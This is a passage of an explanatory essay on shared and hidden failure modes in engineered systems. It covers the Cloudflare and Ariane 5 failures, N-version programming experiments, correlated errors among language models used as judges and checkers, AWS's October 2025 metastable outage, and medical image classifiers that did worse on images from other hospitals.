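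Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to its software that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot. A machine-learning model makes the estimate from traits called features. Cloudflare lists the features in a file and sends a new version to its whole network every few minutes so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. For speed, the software reserves memory in advance for at most 200 features. The model was using about 60, a safety factor of about 3.3.

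That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The program that built the feature file asked for a list of columns without specifying which set of tables it wanted. Before the change it had received one set, and now it received duplicates from the underlying tables as well. The file grew past 200 features, and the software met an error that its programmers had not told it how to handle, so it stopped. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200. Its account does not explain the difference.)

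The engineers were changing the database gradually, which should have limited the damage, but each new file went to the entire network at once. Some files came from updated parts of the database and others from parts not yet updated, so for a while the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern looked so unlike an internal error that Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack.

In both the Cloudflare and Ariane failures, people had compared a fixed limit with the inputs they were used to, and a change made for other reasons then produced much larger inputs. In both systems, an inessential part also stopped an essential one, even though a rocket can fly without realigning its sensors and a web page can load without a bot score.

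The new demand on Ariane 5 was real, and it was predictable because engineers had already simulated the trajectory many times. Cloudflare's extra rows were junk, and someone planning a change to database permissions had no obvious reason to think about bot scores. A file's length also has no physical limit, so a safety factor of 3.3 offered less protection than it would against a load that varies within known bounds.

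Any remedy proposed after Ariane that relies on a run-time check also needs a safe response when the check fails. Unlike Ariane's programmers, Cloudflare's had written their limit of 200 into the code, which checked it while running. The check worked, but the software still stopped. Ariane's inertial units had also detected their error before they shut down.

### Failing gradually

The Inquiry Board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data and that, where technically possible, a software error should affect only the task in which it occurs. It also advised engineers to switch off any function not needed during flight, which alone would have saved the rocket.

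Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reaches similar conclusions. It identifies two places where better error handling would probably have protected customers. The bot software could have fallen back on tested default values when it received a bad file, and the main software could have let traffic through when the bot software failed.

The default has to be a good one. Some customers were still on an older version of the main software, which gave every request a bot score of zero instead of producing error pages. Those who had chosen to block bots turned real visitors away. Letting traffic through by default is reasonable for a system that scores bots, but would be dangerous for one that checks passwords.

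On 5 December 2025, before Cloudflare had finished its repairs, a change to a security tool caused another outage. It affected 28% of the applications on the network for about 25 minutes. The faulty code tried to use an object that did not exist, so raising the limit of 200 after the November outage would not have prevented this one.

In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had completed the work. Its software now keeps the last working configuration if a new one is unreadable, and most of the company's own configuration changes spread in stages and are reversed automatically if errors rise. Cloudflare expects that the November change would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before being caught. Its prediction is plausible because the bad file caused visible errors within minutes, but a fault that took days to appear could still pass through every stage.

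Unlike the other remedies, releasing a change in stages can reveal a false assumption that nobody has thought to write down or check. But it only works if the system can meet the new conditions gradually, and a rocket's first flight exposes all of its software at once. For Ariane 5, the nearest equivalent was a full simulation with the real inertial units, which the board judged technically feasible.

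## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same program as the active unit and failed with it. One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job. Suppose two such programs each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are independent, meaning that one program's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing, both fail once in a million uses (1,000 × 1,000). With three such programs and a majority vote, at least two fail about three times in a million uses.

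This technique, N-version programming, dates from the late 1970s. Its supporters expected a very large safety margin from ordinary programs, and some also expected to save money on testing. One suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. The safety margin depended on the programs failing independently, an assumption that engineers had borrowed from hardware, where parts often wear out at unrelated times.

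### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to work out 15 conditions, most of them geometric, from a set of simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

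The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th, heavily tested program. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

The programs were individually reliable. Of the 27, 23 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average program failed on about 700.

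Some inputs will defeat two programs by chance even if failures are independent. If P is the chance that two or more programs fail on a given input, n is the number of inputs and K is the number on which two or more actually failed, the test statistic is

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

Knight and Leveson used the failure rates of the individual programs to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the expected number of these joint failures as 127. The actual number was 1,255. The standard deviation is about 11, the square root of 127, so the actual number was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. At least three programs failed on 704 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of the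 inputs.

### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0 and 0.05 degrees differ by less than one part in a million, so a comparison with limited precision can treat the two angles as equal.

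Another shared fault occurred in checking whether three points lay on a straight line, using the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail.

Some programs failed on the same inputs because of mistakes in quite different parts of the code. This puzzled the researchers until they saw that those inputs led each program into a calculation it got wrong. Differences in the programmers' backgrounds did not do much to prevent shared failures. The shared faults turned up at both universities, and a program by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience failed on some of the same inputs as one by a student with none.

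### Why difficult inputs undo independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a job, and let θ be the fraction of them that fail on a particular input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

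chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so independence requires that too.

Suppose two programs fail only on the same difficult 1% of inputs, and each independently fails on one in ten of those. Each program's overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together once in a million uses. But on a difficult input, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the true rate of joint failure is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. Testing either program alone would give the correct figure of 1 in 1,000 but would not reveal the higher rate of joint failure.

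Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a designer would need. In one example, a single program fails twice in 10,000 uses, and the target is less than one failure in a billion. If the programs fail independently, five with a majority vote are enough. With a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, it takes 17. They had to invent that spread because nobody had yet measured one.

Voting can make a wrong answer more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a program chosen at random has a 60% chance of being wrong, and a majority vote of three has about a 65% chance.

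The model assumes that all the programs come from the same population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to teams that use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, joint failures can be rarer than if the programs failed independently. This is a reason to deliberately choose different methods instead of relying on separating the teams.

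### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the technique properly. They objected that the programs were small, that the programmers were students working on a class project, that nobody had imposed a development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

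In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measurement, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published a test of whether its programs failed independently. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which gave the teams less freedom to write different programs than the students had. The students' programs also failed less often than those in any earlier UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

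The critics were right that a short program written by students is weak evidence about an aircraft's control software, and the original paper had said that its result might not extend to other programs. But they had no data to support their claim that a better process would restore independence, and a later experiment led by NASA is evidence against it. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics took part in the analysis, which again rejected independence.

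### How much voting still helps

Knight and Leveson's figures show a large benefit from redundant programs, and they never concluded that such programs were useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and run code. They gave the original specification to five agent systems with 23 models, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 tests.

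| Programs | Average failures per million inputs, one program | Average failures per million inputs, three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 by students | 700 | 40 |
| NASA, 20 by university teams | 6,000 | 200 |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 by AI agents | 387 | 131 |

Voting made the students' programs about 17 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 1 failure instead of 40.

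The gain for the AI-written programs was smaller, and much of it came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the others failed about 173 times on average. Two or more of the AI-written programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Many of these programs made the same mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 8. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three of the study's programming languages.

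Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, comprising 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. This proportion fell to 24% when the same model wrote all five programs. Changing the model's instructions made almost no difference. Many of the models were small or old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

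### How safety engineers allow for common causes

Engineers who assess redundant equipment now allow for shared failures instead of simply multiplying the units' failure rates. In a common method, they assume that some fraction of a unit's failures, called beta, will also affect the other unit. If each unit fails once in 1,000 uses and beta is 10%, both fail together about once in 10,000 uses. Coinciding independent failures add less than one joint failure per million uses, so making the units more reliable hardly helps unless it also reduces the shared failures.

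The international standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating beta in hardware. Physical separation, different technologies and different maintenance staff lower the estimate, which usually lies between 0.5% and 10%. For comparison, Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that an average pair of their programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, or roughly 2% of an average program's failures. This is about 36 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently.

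Some regulators also cap the reliability a designer may claim. Britain's nuclear regulator generally does not accept a figure better than one failure in 100,000 demands for a system whose redundant parts could fail from a shared cause, even if multiplying the parts' failure probabilities gives a better one. A cap makes sense because no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software needs, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

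Designers can also use alternatives to voting. A reactor can have one shutdown system that responds to temperature and another that responds to pressure, so that the two do not receive the same difficult inputs. A system that has a safe state can switch to it when its programs disagree. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This method handles any error that only one program makes, but it does not detect an identical error in both.

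Redundant parts can also interfere with one another, as Amazon's redundant update programs did in October 2025.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies now use language models to grade other models' answers, review code and watch for misbehaviour, often assuming that a second model will catch what the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on public records of multiple-choice answers. In one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

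Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. This is the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, and it undermines checking at least as much as shared training data would. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

A panel of models has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

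9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that nine independent judges would reach. People disagree about some of these sentences, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Still, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better on all three sets of sentences.

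*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions. In one case, A and B fail on the first question, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and none on the fourth. In another case, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. In both cases each model fails twice and each pair fails together once, but all three fail together only in the second case. Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method of voting or picking the best of their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain.

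### Using one model to check another

When a model makes a false claim and its checker accepts it, nobody gets a warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5%, independent models both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3 the figure is about 2.5%. At worst it is 5%, and then the first model catches nothing that the second one misses.

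In tests on 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from another developer lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of interpreting the models' verdicts, that share rose slightly. The models' error rates mattered at least as much as whether they came from different developers, so a more accurate checker from the same family can be the better choice.

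Users often lack the correct answers they would need to measure shared error. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking models opposite questions, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models both say yes to both questions, they certainly share an error. This check misses the error if both models say no to the first question and yes to the second, because those answers are consistent with each other.

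Using a different model as a second reviewer can still help catch errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two reviews by that model found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 57%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

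Repeating a check helps less than it seems to, because some errors get past the same checker every time. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and its checker accepts every right answer but can never recognise 20 of the wrong ones. However many times the checker runs, at least 20 of the accepted answers, or about 2%, are wrong. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives this limit and cites a test in which 14 models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output, although they caught the same errors in text from an outside source. Running the code or checking a proof by computer can catch some errors that every model overlooks.

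## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 and services that do not recover from a short shock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, databases and other services over the internet. Late on 19 October 2025, two of its update programs interfered with each other and erased the address of a central database in its Northern Virginia region. Engineers restored the address in a little over two and a half hours. Customers still had trouble starting new servers for most of the next day, because the backlog of work from the database outage had overwhelmed another system, which did not recover when the database came back.

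### How two updates erased an address

To reach an online service, a program looks up the service's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS's database service, DynamoDB, runs on a large and changing set of machines, so AWS updates its DNS records automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes a planner program that keeps producing new lists of addresses and three copies of an "enactor" program that apply them. The copies run in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails.

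That night one enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main database address, another enactor had installed a much newer plan there. The slow enactor overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster enactor was just then deleting plans that were many generations old, including the one the slow enactor had just installed. This removed all the addresses from the database's record. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every enactor from installing a new plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

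The three enactors protected AWS if one of them stopped, but not if one ran late. Each enactor checked the age of its plan only once, so the design was safe only if each finished quickly. A test that paused one enactor halfway through its list while the others continued could have revealed this flaw.

### The collapse after the repair

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, depends on a program called the DropletWorkflow Manager. The manager holds a lease, a temporary record of control, on each physical machine and checks the machine every few minutes. These checks need the DynamoDB database. During the DynamoDB outage, virtual servers that were already running kept working, but the leases gradually expired, and EC2 cannot start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease.

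When the database returned, the manager began renewing the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several measures before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues.

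| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | The database's address disappears |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers trace the fault to the DNS records |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the records; the lease manager starts renewing leases and collapses |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarts |
| 5:28 a.m. | Every machine has a lease again |
| 6:21 a.m. | Network settings for new servers start to arrive late |
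| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings arrive on time again |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin to lift the limits on requests |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 is back to normal |

EC2 needed more than 11 hours to recover after the DNS repair, partly because each system that recovered passed a backlog to the next. Once EC2 could start servers again, the system that sends out their network settings fell behind. New servers went into use before their settings arrived, so they failed their health checks. In response, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, repeatedly removed working equipment and put it back. This also put more load on the health-check system. Connection errors stopped after engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

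### Running capacity and recovery capacity

The lease manager's collapse fits a pattern that *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after the event that started it has ended. The paper describes three states. A service in the stable state recovers from a temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state it works normally, but a temporary shock can push it into the metastable failure state, where it does very little useful work even after the shock is over.

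In one of their examples, a database can handle 300 queries a second, and an application retries each failed query once. At 280 queries a second everything works. Then a brief network fault makes the queries fail, the application sends each one twice, and the database receives 560 a second. It can't keep up, so queries keep failing and the application keeps retrying even after the network is repaired. The database can handle the doubled load only if the original load is below 150 queries a second.

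The database therefore has a running capacity of 300 queries a second, but it is sure to recover from a shock only if the load is below its recovery capacity of 150. At a load of 200, its safety factor is 1.5 if calculated from the running capacity, as is usual, but only 0.75 if calculated from the recovery capacity. Testers can find the running capacity by raising the traffic until responses slow down. To find the recovery capacity, they have to overload the service, remove the cause and see whether the service recovers.

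Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a general formula:

recovery capacity = running capacity / (L × C),

where L is the most that the failure can multiply the load and C is the most that it can divide the capacity. If the application retries up to twice, L is 3 and the database's recovery capacity falls to 100. With unlimited retries, no load is certain to be safe. The formula describes the worst case, so a service above its recovery capacity may still survive many shocks.

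### How 20 late requests can use up the spare capacity

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a retry storm, in which repeated requests keep a server overloaded. Their server can handle 35 requests per time step, and clients normally send 30. Clients resend an unanswered request every four steps until they get a reply.

If 20 requests have timed out, clients resend about 20 / 4 = 5 of them in each step, which uses up the spare capacity. If 40 have timed out, clients resend about 10 in each step. The server then receives 40 messages and handles 35, so its queue grows by 5 every step and more requests time out. The paper uses the same threshold, (35 − 30) × 4 = 20, without deriving it. This threshold is an estimate because it assumes that clients resend at an even rate, whereas a surge makes many requests time out together.

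In the simulation, the system recovered from one surge in client demand and briefly answered more requests than usual because more had arrived. After a harsher surge, unanswered requests piled up without limit, although demand had returned to 30 requests per step. By then, much of the server's work was on copies of requests it had already answered.

A rough calculation shows how two similar surges can end so differently. Suppose clients send 60 requests a step during a surge, so the queue grows by 25 a step, and send 30 a step afterward. If the surge lasts four steps, 100 requests are left waiting. The last of them gets an answer in about three steps, before its sender tries again, and the server clears the queue in 20 steps. If the surge lasts eight steps, 200 are left waiting, and a new request takes nearly six steps to reach the front, so clients send every request at least twice. The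 30 new requests a step soon become at least 60 messages a step, and the queue never clears.

Huang and colleagues saw an equally sharp boundary in a real database, MongoDB, running on three servers. They briefly took away most of the main server's processor time while clients kept sending requests, retrying each request up to four times.

| Processor time removed | Duration | Requests a second | Outcome |
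|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients eventually made about 20,000 attempts a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. The paper shows one run for each setting, so repeating the experiment might move the exact boundary. But an engineer who had seen the database survive the nine-second shock would have had little reason to expect a ten-second shock to bring it down permanently.

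### A survey of public incident reports

To find out how common metastable failures are, Huang and colleagues searched incident reports published by cloud companies and smaller organisations. They read more than 600, according to slides from their USENIX talk. They looked for a temporary trigger, a process that amplified the problem and kept it going, and typical remedies such as turning away traffic. They found 21 cases, including four each at AWS, Google and Microsoft's Azure, and added one from inside Twitter. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were metastable.

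About 45% of the triggers involved engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration or an undetected bug, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures.

Of the 18 incidents with a stated duration, seven lasted between 4 and 10 hours. The longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days. The shortest lasted about ten minutes, in a database cluster that normally ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered once the trigger was gone. The paper's text gives 1.5 hours as the shortest duration, but its list includes two shorter incidents. The ten-minute incident is arguably not a metastable failure, but it is a useful example of a service with enough capacity to recover.

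The survey can't show what share of all outages are metastable, because companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents. Many reports also gave so little detail that the researchers had to use their judgement, and they marked several cases as only plausible.

### Why operators accept the vulnerable state

Operators usually run services in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is much cheaper. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, which keeps copies of popular items and answers 90% of requests. The service can now take 3,000 requests a second, since only 300 of them reach the database. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database. To survive that, the operator would need a database ten times as large, most of which would be idle on a normal day.

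The cache may also be unable to refill. The application copies an item into the cache when the database returns it, but an overloaded database returns it after the request has timed out. The cache therefore stays empty, and requests keep going to the database and overloading it.

Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, argues that systems cannot always avoid the vulnerable state, and that operators should concentrate on resisting triggers and protecting the parts that are hardest to expand, such as databases. This is reasonable if operators know how vulnerable their systems are, but Huang and colleagues describe the choice of how close to the limit to run a system as a best guess.

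Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, praised the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers, hospitals and operations researchers already knew such problems well. He also compared these problems to Rasmussen's account of how cutting costs brings an accident closer. A cache that lets a company avoid buying nine more databases is a good example, because the company sees the saving every month but doesn't see the recovery capacity it has lost.

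### Stopping the loop

Engineers can weaken a retry storm by limiting how many times clients retry a request. A limit of two retries keeps the load to at most three times its normal level. Clients can also wait longer after each failure (backoff). In the model with 35 requests a step, 20 overdue requests produce 5 retries a step if clients resend every 4 steps, but fewer than one if they resend every 32. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that backoff eliminates the failure in their model, but it also makes someone whose request simply got lost wait longer for a reply.

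They prefer to have the server handle original requests before retries. After the eight-step surge, the server would ignore the retries and work through the 200 waiting originals. With 30 new requests arriving and 35 answered in each step, it would clear the backlog in 40 steps. Users would not have to wait for a backoff period, but the server must be able to tell a retry from a new request.

Shedding load, or refusing some requests, was the most common remedy in the survey. It requires no change to the software, but operators have to refuse enough requests. Charapko gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second when running normally but only 500 while recovering, and whose normal load is 750. Once it has failed, returning the load to 750 does not help, and operators may have to turn away a third of their normal users until it recovers.

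Some repairs have made later failures worse. After an outage of AWS's SimpleDB database in 2014, engineers decided that its servers should keep retrying a central service instead of giving up. About a year later, DynamoDB had a similar failure in which storage servers kept retrying and greatly increased the load. Spotify's engineers added detailed logging of failed requests after an incident in 2013, and during the next incident the extra logging increased the work each retry required.

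### Predicting which shocks a service can survive

Testing every combination of load, queue length and timeout on a real service would take far too long. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues at AWS and two research institutions narrow down which combinations to test with a mathematical model that runs in seconds. They check its predictions in a simulation, then in an imitation service on real cloud machines, and finally on the real service.

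In their example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 5, so its safety factor is 2. Clients wait 5 seconds before retrying, up to five times. The team raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The simulated server did not recover in the remaining half hour when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold only 35. A request at the back of the longer queue waits about 15 seconds, long after its client has retried, while one at the back of the shorter queue waits 3.5 seconds. The shorter queue made the service safer, but it also means refusing some requests during small surges that a longer queue would have absorbed.

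*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to predict how long recovery will take. In a simulation of a server that handles 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, a 200-second surge filled the queue, which was still full 10 minutes later. Without retries, a queue of 100 requests would have drained in about 200 seconds. The server recovered quickly when the load was cut to 8 requests a second. Because clients could retry three times, the worst-case formula would guarantee recovery only below 2.5 requests a second. A model of the particular service can therefore keep operators from turning away far more users than necessary.

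The predictions depend on how well the model matches the service. In the first AWS study, the imitation service produced a 20% higher share of retries after the surge than the simulation did, and the team had not yet found out why. The team says its models have little practical value until a test on the real service confirms the result. They presented this work in May 2025, five months before the lease manager collapsed, and were already applying it to some of AWS's control services.

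### Is overload the cause or a symptom?

The AWS researchers define a metastable failure as a congestive collapse that sustains itself, and Huang and colleagues also define it in terms of overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues regard overload as a symptom and the cause as a cycle in which each component's attempt to recover sets another one back. In a retry storm, for example, clients resend requests to get their answers, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order, so the answers take longer to arrive. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that every metastable failure in their model requires such a cycle. A system with such a cycle may still recover, depending on the order in which its parts act.

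Their main evidence comes from a large gaming platform. After some of its servers crashed, the number of active servers kept rising and falling, even once the crashed ones were usable again. The remaining servers were too busy to send the regular signals that showed they were running, so a management program put them to sleep and woke others. Sleeping took effect faster than waking, which left too few servers for a while, and those became too busy to send their signals. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake, and proved that it recovers under their assumptions.

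An engineer who looked only for slow networks and long queues would have missed the cause of this incident, since neither played a part. But the servers stopped responding because they were overloaded, so the case shows that the interaction matters, not that overload is merely a symptom.

The two sides also disagree about how common retry storms are. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) argues from experience with one very large system that load surges, capacity drops and retry storms are at most a small part of metastable behaviour. Huang's survey found retries in more than half of its cases, but it looked for signs of amplified work and would tend to miss cases without them. Neither is good evidence of how common retry storms are in data centres in general.

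The disagreement affects what engineers would change in AWS's lease manager. If overload is the cause, the natural fix is to limit incoming work. AWS plans to do this in one of its EC2 systems, based on queue length. If the interaction is the cause, engineers should also ask why unfinished attempts expired and went back into the queue. Allowing more time for each attempt when the queue is long might let the manager finish them.

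### Breaking a service on purpose

Some companies cause failures deliberately, a practice called fault injection, to find out how their services respond while engineers are watching. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes planned outages of Chubby, a service that programs on many machines use to agree on which of them may do a task. Chubby's worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it, and when it did fail, many of those services failed too. Google's engineers therefore set a target for its reliability and tried not to exceed it by much. In any quarter when Chubby had not already missed the target, they took it down on purpose. This exposed new dependencies soon after teams added them. The book gives no estimate of how many failures the outages prevented.

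The evidence is better for testing how software responds to errors. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Ding Yuan and colleagues studied 198 failures in five widely used data systems. They found that 92% of the catastrophic failures happened because the software mishandled errors it had already detected, and judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of them.

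Rehearsing a full recovery also seems to help. Netflix had practised moving its traffic out of an entire AWS region before DynamoDB's long outage in September 2015, and it reported only a brief disruption. This is Netflix's own account of one event, and a company that runs such drills is probably careful in other ways too.

A drill tests only the kind of failure it creates. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. The site was designed to bypass an account system if that system's responses failed, but the system returned invalid responses instead, which locked customers out of their support cases. A drill that switched the account system off would probably have missed this problem.

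A drill may also be too short to reveal this kind of failure. A reliability target of 99.99% allows about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. AWS's leases expired gradually over more than two and a half hours, so a 13-minute database outage might have left the lease manager with few enough renewals to finish in time.

Longer and harsher tests are more informative but can themselves start a metastable failure. At Twitter, a routine test at peak load on a busy day started one in a mature service that had passed regular stress tests. A long queue used up memory, so the program spent more time clearing memory and requests took longer, which lengthened the queue further. Requests kept failing even after engineers cut the load below its pre-test level, and the service recovered only after a restart. Monitoring and a quick response prevented a major outage.

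AWS is adding tests of the lease manager's recovery to its existing tests of performance at large scale. The new tests will be informative only if they include about as many expired leases as a real outage would produce. With a tenth as many, the manager might renew them all before any attempt timed out.

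## Medical image classifiers that scored well and failed at other hospitals

AWS's tests of its lease manager left out recovery from a long outage. The usual held-out test of a medical image classifier has an equally important gap, because it includes no images from other hospitals. When researchers tried such classifiers on those images, many did much worse, partly because they had learned to recognise where an image came from.

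### Pneumonia detection at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

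A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined score was higher because 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of NIH's, so a network that recognises the hospital can give every Mount Sinai image a higher score. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than one without, so this helps when the two images come from different hospitals, but not when they come from the same one.

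Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. For a yes-or-no rule like this one, the AUC is the average of these two percentages, or about 0.86, which matches the figure above.

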